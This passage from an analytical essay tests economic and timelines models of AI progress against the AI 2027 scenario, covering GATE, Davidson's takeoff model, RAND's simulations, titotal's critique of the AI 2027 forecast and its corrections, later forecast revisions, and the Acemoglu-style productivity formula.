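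The investment figure is the easiest to compare with reality. If 10% of world output was fifty times actual investment, then actual investment was about 0.2% of output, so the planner invests roughly 120 times as much as real investors did. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little. Workers earn about 50 trillion dollars a year worldwide, so reaching full automation sooner could justify enormous spending. They also accept that investors may be considering things the model leaves out, such as the cost of robots or the risk of heavy taxes. Heavy early investment produces much of the model's growth in 2027, so an error this large in the only year anybody could check is a good reason to distrust the growth figure.

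Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's results less extreme by adding three assumptions: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two cut initial AI investment from 24% of output to about 15%, still far above the real figure. They stopped there because adding more bottlenecks risked forcing the model to produce the answer they wanted.

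In these results, as in the task model, growth depends on how quickly the share of automated tasks is rising, so a given share doesn't imply a fixed growth rate. To estimate that speed, a tester needs at least two dated automation figures from the scenario.

### What the reviewers objected to

Epoch AI thanked two outside readers, Ben Golub and Ryan Greenblatt, for extensive reviews. Golub, an economist, praised the separate treatment of hardware and software and the attention to bottlenecks. His only real disagreement was with treating digital workers as labour that accumulates, because he thought it more accurate to say that algorithms, software and specialised equipment do. He also called the fixed elasticity a significant limitation, which he expected later work to address. AI that begins by doing routine work for experts may later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between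 people and AI would change during the years the model covers, which he thought could significantly alter its predictions.

Golub also doubted that the world necessarily does too little AI research. Developers don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries, but they also don't bear all the risks. The planner counts only the benefits, which weakens the case for treating $25 trillion as a target.

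Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thought the model was too conservative. In *Comments from Ryan*, he used the word "fatal" for its assumptions about how returns to software research fall near their limits, how much better AI gets at research, and whether AI can speed up the building of chip factories, and he considered them equivalent to ignoring superhuman AI. The model also sets aside no compute for research experiments, which he thought used more compute than training. When he ran the online version, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper.

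His objection about research has a clear basis in the equations. For software, GATE uses the earlier feedback equation with spending as the research effort:

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}$$

where $I$ is the spending and $\theta$ sets the overall pace. AI workers don't appear in the equation. They can speed up research only indirectly, by making the economy richer so that it can spend more. *GATE* defends this as a simplification that suits both human and automated research, but the two differ when a company's AI workforce grows much faster than its budget. Golub's and Greenblatt's objections can both be correct, because one concerns the economy and the other concerns AI research.

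### Searching for settings that reproduce a story

Running a model at its default settings shows what its builders expect, which is rarely what a story's author assumed. To test a story, the modeller works backwards:

1. Fix the quantities that the story asserts, with their dates and a tolerance for each.
2. List the parameters that the story leaves open, and write down the range that evidence supports for each one.
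3. Search for settings that bring the model's results within the tolerances.
4. Compare those settings with the ranges from step 2.

A computer can do the third step by minimising a measure of misfit, such as

$$M(\theta) = \sum_j \left(\frac{\ln m_j(\theta) - \ln a_j}{w_j}\right)^2$$

where $\theta$ now stands for all the open parameters, $a_j$ is a figure in the story, $m_j$ is the model's value for it and $w_j$ is the tolerance. Logarithms make a figure that is twice too high count the same as one that is half what it should be.

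If a scenario fits the model badly at every parameter setting, it is inconsistent under that model. Often, though, the scenario works only with an unusual value, such as compute that costs a tenth of what anyone expects, and the author then has to defend that value.

GATE itself uses a small version of this method to estimate what share of tasks computers already do. It sets the other parameters to their baseline values and solves for the share of tasks that reproduces the known share of world output spent on computing. The estimate depends on those other values, so an error in the elasticity, for example, would change it too.

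A search for settings that reproduce a story can fail because the computation gets stuck, even when the story is possible. Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the model becomes unreliable for some settings, and suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether an odd result persists. A tester should do this before declaring a story impossible. If very different settings reproduce the same story, a tester can't tell from its figures which ones the author had in mind.

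### AI 2027's nine months of research

AI 2027's multipliers imply 113 months of ordinary algorithmic progress between January and September 2027. If algorithms ordinarily triple in efficiency every year, they would become about 31,000 times as efficient in those nine months ($3^{113/12}$). Some consequences of that claim can be worked out from the two models' equations and published results, without a new simulation.

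Davidson's model requires the claim to be expressed in operations at 2020 efficiency. Efficiency triples each year, so after seven years, one operation at the start of 2027 is worth about 2,200 operations at 2020 efficiency. A training run of $10^{28}$ operations, the size that OpenBrain's datacentres allow, is worth $2.2 \times 10^{31}$. With the story's multipliers, a run of that size passes $10^{32}$, enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, in late May. It passes $10^{36}$, enough for all of them, in early October. If the run is as large as Agent-4's $4 \times 10^{28}$ throughout, the dates are mid-January and late September.

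Takeoff therefore lasts between four and eight months. Davidson gives a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, so this is fast but within his range. AI 2027 also reaches his compute requirement for full cognitive ability just before its superintelligence arrives, although he expected that level of compute much later.

The agreement covers only the length of takeoff. In Davidson's account, takeoffs shorter than a year depend heavily on companies quickly moving a larger share of the world's chips into training, while AI 2027 relies on software progress. The published results don't show whether his model would still produce such a short takeoff with training compute held nearly constant. Somebody would have to run that case to determine whether the model supports the scenario.

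GATE gives a clearer answer. By late September, software has to improve 50 times as fast as normal even though the easiest 31,000-fold improvement has already happened. Rearranging the software equation, spending on research must rise by a factor of

$$50^{1/\lambda} \times 31{,}000^{1/r}$$

where $r = \lambda/\phi$ is the return to software research. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 is generous to the story, because it means that extra spending causes no duplicated work. Suppose the ordinary pace costs 40 billion dollars a year, the whole of OpenBrain's compute bill in 2026.

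| r | Source of the estimate | Rise in research spending | Annual rate in late September | Compared with world output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Computer vision | 280,000-fold | 11,000 trillion dollars | More than 100 times |
| 1.89 | Language models, central | 12,000-fold | 480 trillion | 4.6 times |
| 3.21 | Language models, top of range | 1,300-fold | 50 trillion | 48% |
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgement | 660-fold | 27 trillion | 26% |

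No row of the table resembles AI 2027, in which AI does about 8% of the world's jobs in October and nobody has diverted a quarter of world output to software research. The table also ignores GATE's limit on how efficient software can become, which would make the claim even harder to reproduce. Potlogea and Ho reach the same conclusion, noting that GATE allows software to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year.

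An author who believes AI 2027 can reasonably argue that the model is wrong, not the scenario. In the scenario, AI systems do the research, and OpenBrain doesn't have to pay them. Agent-4's copies supply as much working time as 15 million people. At a million dollars a year each, that many human researchers would cost 15 trillion dollars. This is more than half of what the claim requires at an $r$ of 4, and Agent-4's better judgement might make up the difference. At an $r$ of 1.89, it is only about 3% of what the claim requires.

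Replacing money with AI labour therefore makes the claim hold up only if the returns to research are very high and the AI workers can do without the extra compute for experiments that so much money would have bought. These two assumptions also mattered most in the check on research speed.

### RAND's thousand runs

Researchers can also draw many sets of parameters for an integrated simulation and study the spread of results. Sytsma (2025) did this for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. He compared a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them as workers and researchers and make copies of itself. He ran each 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045.

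In Agent World, output is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\left[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\right]^{1-\alpha}$$

where $L_H$ is human workers, $L_{AI}$ is AI agents and $\omega$ is how many people each agent can replace. The number of agents depends on the stock of compute. People and agents are perfect substitutes, so the model has none of the bottlenecks between tasks that limit growth in GATE. Sytsma chose this deliberately to get an upper bound. He also assumed that AI is safe and that displaced workers cause no disruption.

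| | Tool World | Agent World | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth, mean of runs | 2.0% | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| Average annual growth, median of runs | 2.0% | 4.6% | 2.6 points |

The mean exceeds the median because growth is extremely fast in a few runs. These runs raise the average GDP ratio even more. After twenty years at the mean growth rates of 5.8% and 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be 2.1 times as large as Tool World's. At the median rates, it would be 1.7 times as large. Sytsma reports an average ratio of 3.55 in 2045, because in some runs Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger. A scenario writer who cites 3.55 as a typical outcome would overstate the usual gap. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster.

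Some of the difference follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. He calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising, because the number of people limits growth only in Tool World. The size of the advantage is more informative, but it depends mainly on how many agents a given amount of compute can run and what share of GDP goes into compute. He drew the number of agents per unit of compute from a range spanning a factor of 1,000, and labelled it "highly speculative" in a table that grades the evidence for every parameter. A table like this would help with the fourth step of testing a story.

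Davidson's model sets investment by a rule, GATE's planner chooses it, and Sytsma drew it at random from between 0.3% and 10% of GDP and held it constant through each run. Sytsma's model can't be used to test whether investors would want to spend that much. But it avoids GATE's implausible surge in investment at the start, and a tester can enter a scenario's investment share directly.

A tester can also use the 1,000 runs as a rough search by keeping the ones that match a story and looking at what they have in common. Sytsma did something similar when he grouped runs by the share of researchers who are AI agents. Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but its advantage in annual growth exceeded 30 percentage points by 2045 when they made up at least 90%.

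Growth that fast would be explosive, but it comes much later than in AI 2027. In most of Sytsma's runs, Agent World starts to pull away from Tool World only after 10 to 15 years, between 2035 and 2040. To get "stratospheric" growth in 2028, a tester would have to assume far more compute, or far more capable agents per unit of compute, than in a typical run.

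## How the AI 2027 timelines model was disputed, revised and graded

Nearly every calculation about AI 2027 so far has assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In a timelines forecast published with the story in April 2025, Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, argued that such a date was plausible. Outsiders have since gone through the forecast's code, and its authors have corrected the forecast, replaced it and compared the story with events.

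### From time horizons to a date

The forecast starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. METR gives AI systems coding and research tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

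The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated that this would require a horizon of 10 years of work, while Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months. At 2,000 working hours a year, those targets are about 16 and 10 doublings from 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in the median case. The model then adds a few months for making the coder fast and cheap, and shortens the estimated time to account for AI's growing help with research. It repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values to produce a range of dates.

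The shape of the curve matters more than any of these steps. Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take

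$$T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

months. With $T = 4.5$ and $d = 0.9$, the total can never exceed 45 months.

| Doublings | Horizon reached from 15 minutes | Months if each is 10% shorter | Months if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 weeks of work | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | 130 years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 130,000 years | 43 | 135 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 45 | Never |

Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings. If the target was originally ten doublings away, this delays the date by about 10 months on the superexponential curve and 45 months on the exponential one. The choice of target also matters less on the superexponential curve. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but it comes only 8 months later on that curve, compared with 28 months later on the exponential one.

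These are months at the 2024 rate of progress. The horizon in the model depends on effective compute, so if AI speeds up research, the same doublings take less calendar time.

### The curve that reaches infinity

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, objected to this curve more than to anything else in the forecast. The formula for the date when the curve reaches infinity, $T/(1-d)$, includes neither the starting horizon nor the target. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a target of a trillion years, the superhuman coder would still arrive before the end of 2029. A Reddit user who reran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035.

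The forecast also gave no range for the 10%, although changing that figure has a large effect on the result. The model would reach infinity after 90 months if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, and after 30 months if each were 15% shorter.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in late 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. It says doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so less capable systems would also have slower doublings, and the whole curve should shift to the right. Ten doublings further back on the same curve, a doubling takes 12.9 months instead of 4.5, and getting from there to the present takes 84 months. A thousandfold shorter starting horizon therefore adds seven years to the forecast instead of ten months.

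That is a good answer for a world with weaker AI. It doesn't help if METR's tasks have mismeasured the horizon, because the observed doubling time then stays the same and the date barely changes. The date still depends mainly on how long the first doubling takes and the rate at which doublings shorten, and nobody had measured that rate.

The AI Futures Project has two reasons for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. The first, from METR's own paper, is that an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, since it would mean completing tasks that take a person forever. The project replied that people use the term to measure either how hard tasks are, in which case some task will always be out of reach, or how long people take to do them, in which case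 an AI only has to match people at every length.

Lifland supports the second reading with a thought experiment about human programmers sped up a hundredfold. If a programmer succeeds at a very long task only 2% of the time, the faster version can make 100 independent attempts in the same time. The probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, so the task is within the faster programmer's 80% horizon if the programmer can recognise a success. But even if the horizon becomes infinite at some point, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before, so the argument doesn't establish when doublings begin to shorten. Lifland accepts this possibility but considers such a sudden change unlikely.

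The second reason is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning better and noticing mistakes, which helps with every long task. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

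Lifland later estimated how hard different doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for $d$. Comparing hours with weeks gave a $d$ of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. By his intuition, then, the curve speeds up too early and not enough later. The project tried other functions but found none that was both better and about as simple, so it kept this one with a median $d$ of 0.92. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve then reaches infinity after 56 months instead of 45.

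The authors conceded that their original case for the superexponential curve was underdeveloped. They dropped their argument that superexponential growth was more likely because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that shorter delays would make progress look faster than it was. Even so, the authors now think they should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%.

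### An error worth nine months

AI systems speed up research before they can replace any programmer, and the model has to assume how this help grows. Lifland's median values were a progress multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. In between, the code used

$$m = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of the way travelled. Halfway there, the multiplier is 3.06.

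titotal ran the model backwards to see what it implied about the past. For 2022 it gave an overall speed of about 0.6, as if AI had been holding researchers back. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. A multiplier that compares progress with and without AI should not fall below 1 merely because AI used to be weaker.

The formula wasn't the one Lifland had intended. He had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus one:

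$$m = 1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{p}$$

This gives 1.87 halfway and never falls below 1. Correcting it moved the median date of the superhuman coder back by nine months. The correction also made the superexponential curve fit METR's older data much better, which the authors attribute partly to luck because they hadn't checked the fit before publication. The exponential curve now fits the oldest data worse.

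Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems, and the project paid him and titotal $500 each. All their corrections, plus a few from the authors, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's values. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI 2027's date was still possible in the corrected model, but much less well supported than in the published one.

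### What the text, the code and the graph showed

The authors preferred a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, and then adds time for the remaining gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder, such as working on large codebases without constant feedback. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation code instead used dates each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027.

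An S-shaped curve needs an upper limit, which early data can't determine. The authors guessed a score of 2.0, above the 1.5 that they took to be the best human performance. With a limit of 1.4, the curve would never reach the level of the best humans. When titotal had a computer fit the limit, the resulting curve had nearly stopped rising already, which titotal didn't believe either.

titotal at first accused the authors of leaving the hand-entered dates out of the write-up, then retracted this because a table did include them. The authors denied misrepresenting the code and clarified that the fitted curve had only informed their dates. They largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, blamed a shortage of time, and left it out of their next model.

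A graph caused more trouble because far more people saw it. The AI 2027 website showed a rising curve of time horizons with the caption that each doubling gets 15% easier. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions of it with new measurements that seemed to fit. But the model used 10%, and neither of its methods had produced the curve. Lifland had drawn it as a simplified picture of the story and had run out of time to replace it with a real simulation. The project later found that the curve didn't match its caption because of another coding error.

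The authors apologised but thought titotal overstated the damage. The published curve climbed faster during 2025 than a typical simulation that reached the superhuman coder milestone in March 2027. If they had plotted such a simulation, the new measurements would have appeared to support early dates more strongly.

### Six curves through the same points

METR had only 11 data points when titotal wrote. To show how little these points help in choosing between curves, titotal drew six, gave a plausible explanation for the points each one missed, and endorsed none of them.

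| Assumption | Jurkovic's target (1.5 months) | Lifland's target (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration that never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
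| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The first and fourth kinds of acceleration are hard to tell apart in past data. titotal fitted two curves to METR's points, one with shortening doublings and one gentler, each with three adjustable numbers, and both passed close to the points. By 2030, the first curve gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave one of a few months. In the first fit, each doubling was 8.4% shorter than the last, close to the median of 8% that the authors later chose, so the dispute was about more than that number.

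One new measurement rarely helps much in estimating how fast horizons double. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, the doubling time was about seven months, which matches the long-run trend. The authors also counted the same increase from 1 April, when their simulation started, and got about four months. But they took the interval as 3.2 months when it was 4.2, and the correct result is 5.3 months.

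The AI Futures Project wrote that this part of the critique would have been "very at home on our own blog". The remaining disagreement is about what to do with a model this uncertain. titotal wants strong theory or a good fit to evidence before anyone bases decisions on a model, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that some decisions require a guess anyway, since someone who enters law school because AI is too speculative to consider has in effect assumed that it will arrive late.

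### How the numbers reached the story

The authors began a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, and wrote the story and the supporting forecasts at the same time, although many readers assumed that the models had generated the story.

The compute figures did come from a forecast. An early version existed in 2024, and the authors copied results from it and later versions straight into the story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said that compute figures are easy to change afterwards because the plot hardly depends on them.

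The date was Kokotajlo's early median estimate for when AI would match people in general ability. He had based it on arguments about training AI to carry out long tasks and on a crude forerunner of the benchmarks-and-gaps method. When the published timelines model and other new evidence led him to a later median, the authors considered setting the whole story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of work and wouldn't change the story's implications.

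The takeoff forecast had somewhat more influence. It helped the authors choose the milestones and their multipliers, though Kokotajlo could not remember how much it had changed the pace of events. They had based an earlier practice scenario on a simplified version of Davidson's takeoff model. The timelines and takeoff forecasts both served mostly as sanity checks, and Lifland told AXRP that they mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Kokotajlo has said that the authors would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

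The authors were willing to rewrite the story if the model disagreed with it, so the model had some influence, but only a large disagreement would have prompted a rewrite. A median a year or two after the story's date would not have been enough, and neither would the corrected version's 30% chance by the end of 2027. titotal's corrections therefore weaken the published argument for the date but leave the date's original source in place.

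### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, released in December 2025, simulates AI progress from 2012 onwards, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened. In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best researcher, and finally improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human coding staff. This is a lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which must have a 30-fold advantage in both speed and numbers.

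The date for automated coding still depends on METR's trend, and the key parameter is still the factor by which doublings shorten. Lifland now puts about 90% weight on doublings getting shorter, with a median factor of 0.92 and a wide range around it. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential curve and kept his other values, the automated coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, even the exponential curve puts the automated coder in 2030.

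With Lifland's median values and shortening doublings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model moved this to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the shift to less help from early AI systems, and about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new parameter estimates.

Part of the two years came from a mistake that titotal hadn't pointed out. The old model assumed that AI that doubles research speed also permanently doubles the growth rate of software efficiency, as if improvements never got harder to find.

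The later stages depend on a condition similar to the earlier requirement that $r$ exceed 1. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires accumulated research to grow by some factor, and the gain has to raise research effort by a larger factor through better choice of experiments. In the median case it doesn't, and if only the choice of experiments improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. More chips and better coding also speed up research, so a takeoff can still be quick when this condition fails.

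### Revisions in 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its tasks and measured new models, and both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement about what the measurements mean that he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

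In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 16 hours to a year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes seven more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is 28 months. If the first takes four months and each one after it is 8% shorter than the last, it is 22 months. Researchers would need longer tasks to find out which is happening, and the cost of building such tasks and timing people on them rises steeply with their length.

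Partly for this reason, an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project relies most on a different quantity, called coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

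$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

until about May 2028. With the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey, the wait is 13 months. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, it is almost four years.

Uplift has the advantage that people disagree less about the level an automated coder would need, but the data on it are poor. The fastest recorded growth comes from two surveys at Anthropic, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, and the project suspects that employees overestimate their uplift. METR has found controlled measurements increasingly difficult because programmers no longer want to work without AI.

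A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people chose the inputs to each method. The team admits that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own values for it.

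### Grading the scenario against events

The AI Futures Project has also compared its AI 2027 scenario with what happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast reality moved relative to the scenario for each numerical prediction, and puts the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
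| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | 18 billion dollars | About 20 billion |
| Leading company worth 500 billion dollars | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure is an average across categories, which the authors chose because they think compute is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than its abilities are. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, because seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the authors had published by mistake, so that curve made progress look slower relative to the story.

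The grade for research speed-ups is also questionable. Progress was graded as well behind the forecast, mainly because the authors now think they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. When they published, METR had not yet released its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that there had been significant progress during 2025 and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

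In the August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. At least part of the increase from 65% came from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the story had been furthest from events. The project also recorded a clear miss. The story has China merging its AI companies' research under state direction in mid-2026, and the project had seen no sign of this.

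In the story, the superhuman coder comes 23 months after publication. Dividing that by the pace gives about 31 months at 75%, so the coder would arrive in autumn 2027. At 65%, it would arrive in March 2028. When the authors adjusted the 65% estimate for the slower growth they expect in compute and staff, the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of from late 2027 to mid-2029.

All of the graded predictions concern the years before AI takes over coding, when progress in the story is still fairly steady. They provide little evidence about the story's nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence. At 75% of the story's pace, that period would run from autumn 2027 to autumn 2028.

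## Telling whether a model only restates the story

The AI Futures Project's three methods for estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave similar answers. Such agreement can come from evidence or from the modellers' assumptions, and the output looks the same either way. A check is circular if assumptions taken from the story determined its result, which can happen in four ways.

1. The modeller enters the key claim as an input. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, describes a study from the Bank for International Settlements that assumed AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. The study found GDP almost 30% higher at the end. The assumption alone compounds to 16%, so more than half of the result went in by hand.
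2. The modeller adjusts parameters until the story appears. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, and nobody knows to within a factor of 10,000 how much of it a superhuman coder needs. By choosing the requirement, a modeller can get any date in a four-year span.
3. The structure of the model allows only one kind of outcome. If land is fixed, the population keeps growing and nobody invents anything, people get poorer whatever numbers the modeller enters.
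4. The modeller and the story's author hold the same beliefs. Neither copies a figure from the other, but both guess from the same papers and conversations, so their agreement adds little.

Circular reasoning can support a modest forecast as easily as a dramatic one. One way to forecast AI's effect on growth is to assume that it will match the effect of an earlier technology. The electricity wave of the 1920s in Europe raised productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points a year, and the digital wave in the United States raised it by 0.8. A forecaster who starts from these figures will find that AI adds about a percentage point a year, but that result follows from the assumption that AI is an ordinary technology.

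### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu's very low forecast for AI comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. He then calculates AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years by multiplying four numbers. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows the inputs side by side and lets readers enter their own.

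| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The two products are

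$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 = 0.068,$$

or about 0.07% and 0.68% a year. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all point the same way, and they multiply.

Each gap has a specific cause. Researchers who rated tasks one by one found that a little under 20% were exposed to AI, while others who rated the abilities that jobs require found about 60%. Both figures for profitable automation come from one study, which covered only computer vision and found that American firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed vision tasks at current costs. Acemoglu held that share constant for ten years, whereas Aghion and Bunel assumed computing costs would fall 22% a year, which raises the share to about half.

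Acemoglu's 27% for cost savings is the average of two trial results, a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. The staff's gain later settled at 25% or more. Aghion and Bunel used 25%, and added a 56% gain for programmers that Acemoglu had left out because the trial tested too narrow a task. The last row probably doesn't reflect a disagreement, because Aghion and Bunel say they kept Acemoglu's value, and 57% reproduces the 0.71% that Cunningham quotes from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper.

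Aghion and Bunel's inputs are better on adoption costs, since few people expect computing to stop getting cheaper. The choice is closer on savings, because they give a narrow programming test the same weight as months of data from real customer service. When they ran the formula across the full range of published inputs, they got results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

The formula also limits how much growth the model can produce. Even if AI could affect every task, firms could profitably automate all of them and labour costs fell to nothing, productivity would rise by only 57% in ten years, or 4.6% a year. Extra capital would add something to that, but no inputs bring growth near 30% a year. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so using it assumes that AI's effect is small. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* similarly complains that Acemoglu dismisses two sources of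 growth without good evidence: AI that improves machines already doing a task, and AI that creates new tasks. Someone who cites his 0.66% against AI 2027 is therefore using a model whose results would have contradicted the story whatever the inputs.

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham lists 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. In ten of them, AI adds about 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The highest forecasts are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh's model, and 30 points, from GATE. Cunningham says most economists expect 0.1% to 1.5% a year and AI insiders expect 3% to 30%, and thinks the two groups disagree more about AI than about economics.

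The Acemoglu formula gives some support to this. Exposure and cost savings describe what AI can do. Using Aghion and Bunel's values for only those two inputs raises Acemoglu's answer from 0.66% to 3.0%, while using their values for only the other two, profitability and labour's share, raises it to 1.5%. The profitable share also depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, which is arguably a question about AI too.

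*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, provides contrary evidence. It surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public on their predictions, including what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. It found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI and less about how soon it will arrive. The median respondent in every group, including the AI company employees, expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year, which is half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast and well below the range Cunningham gives for insiders.

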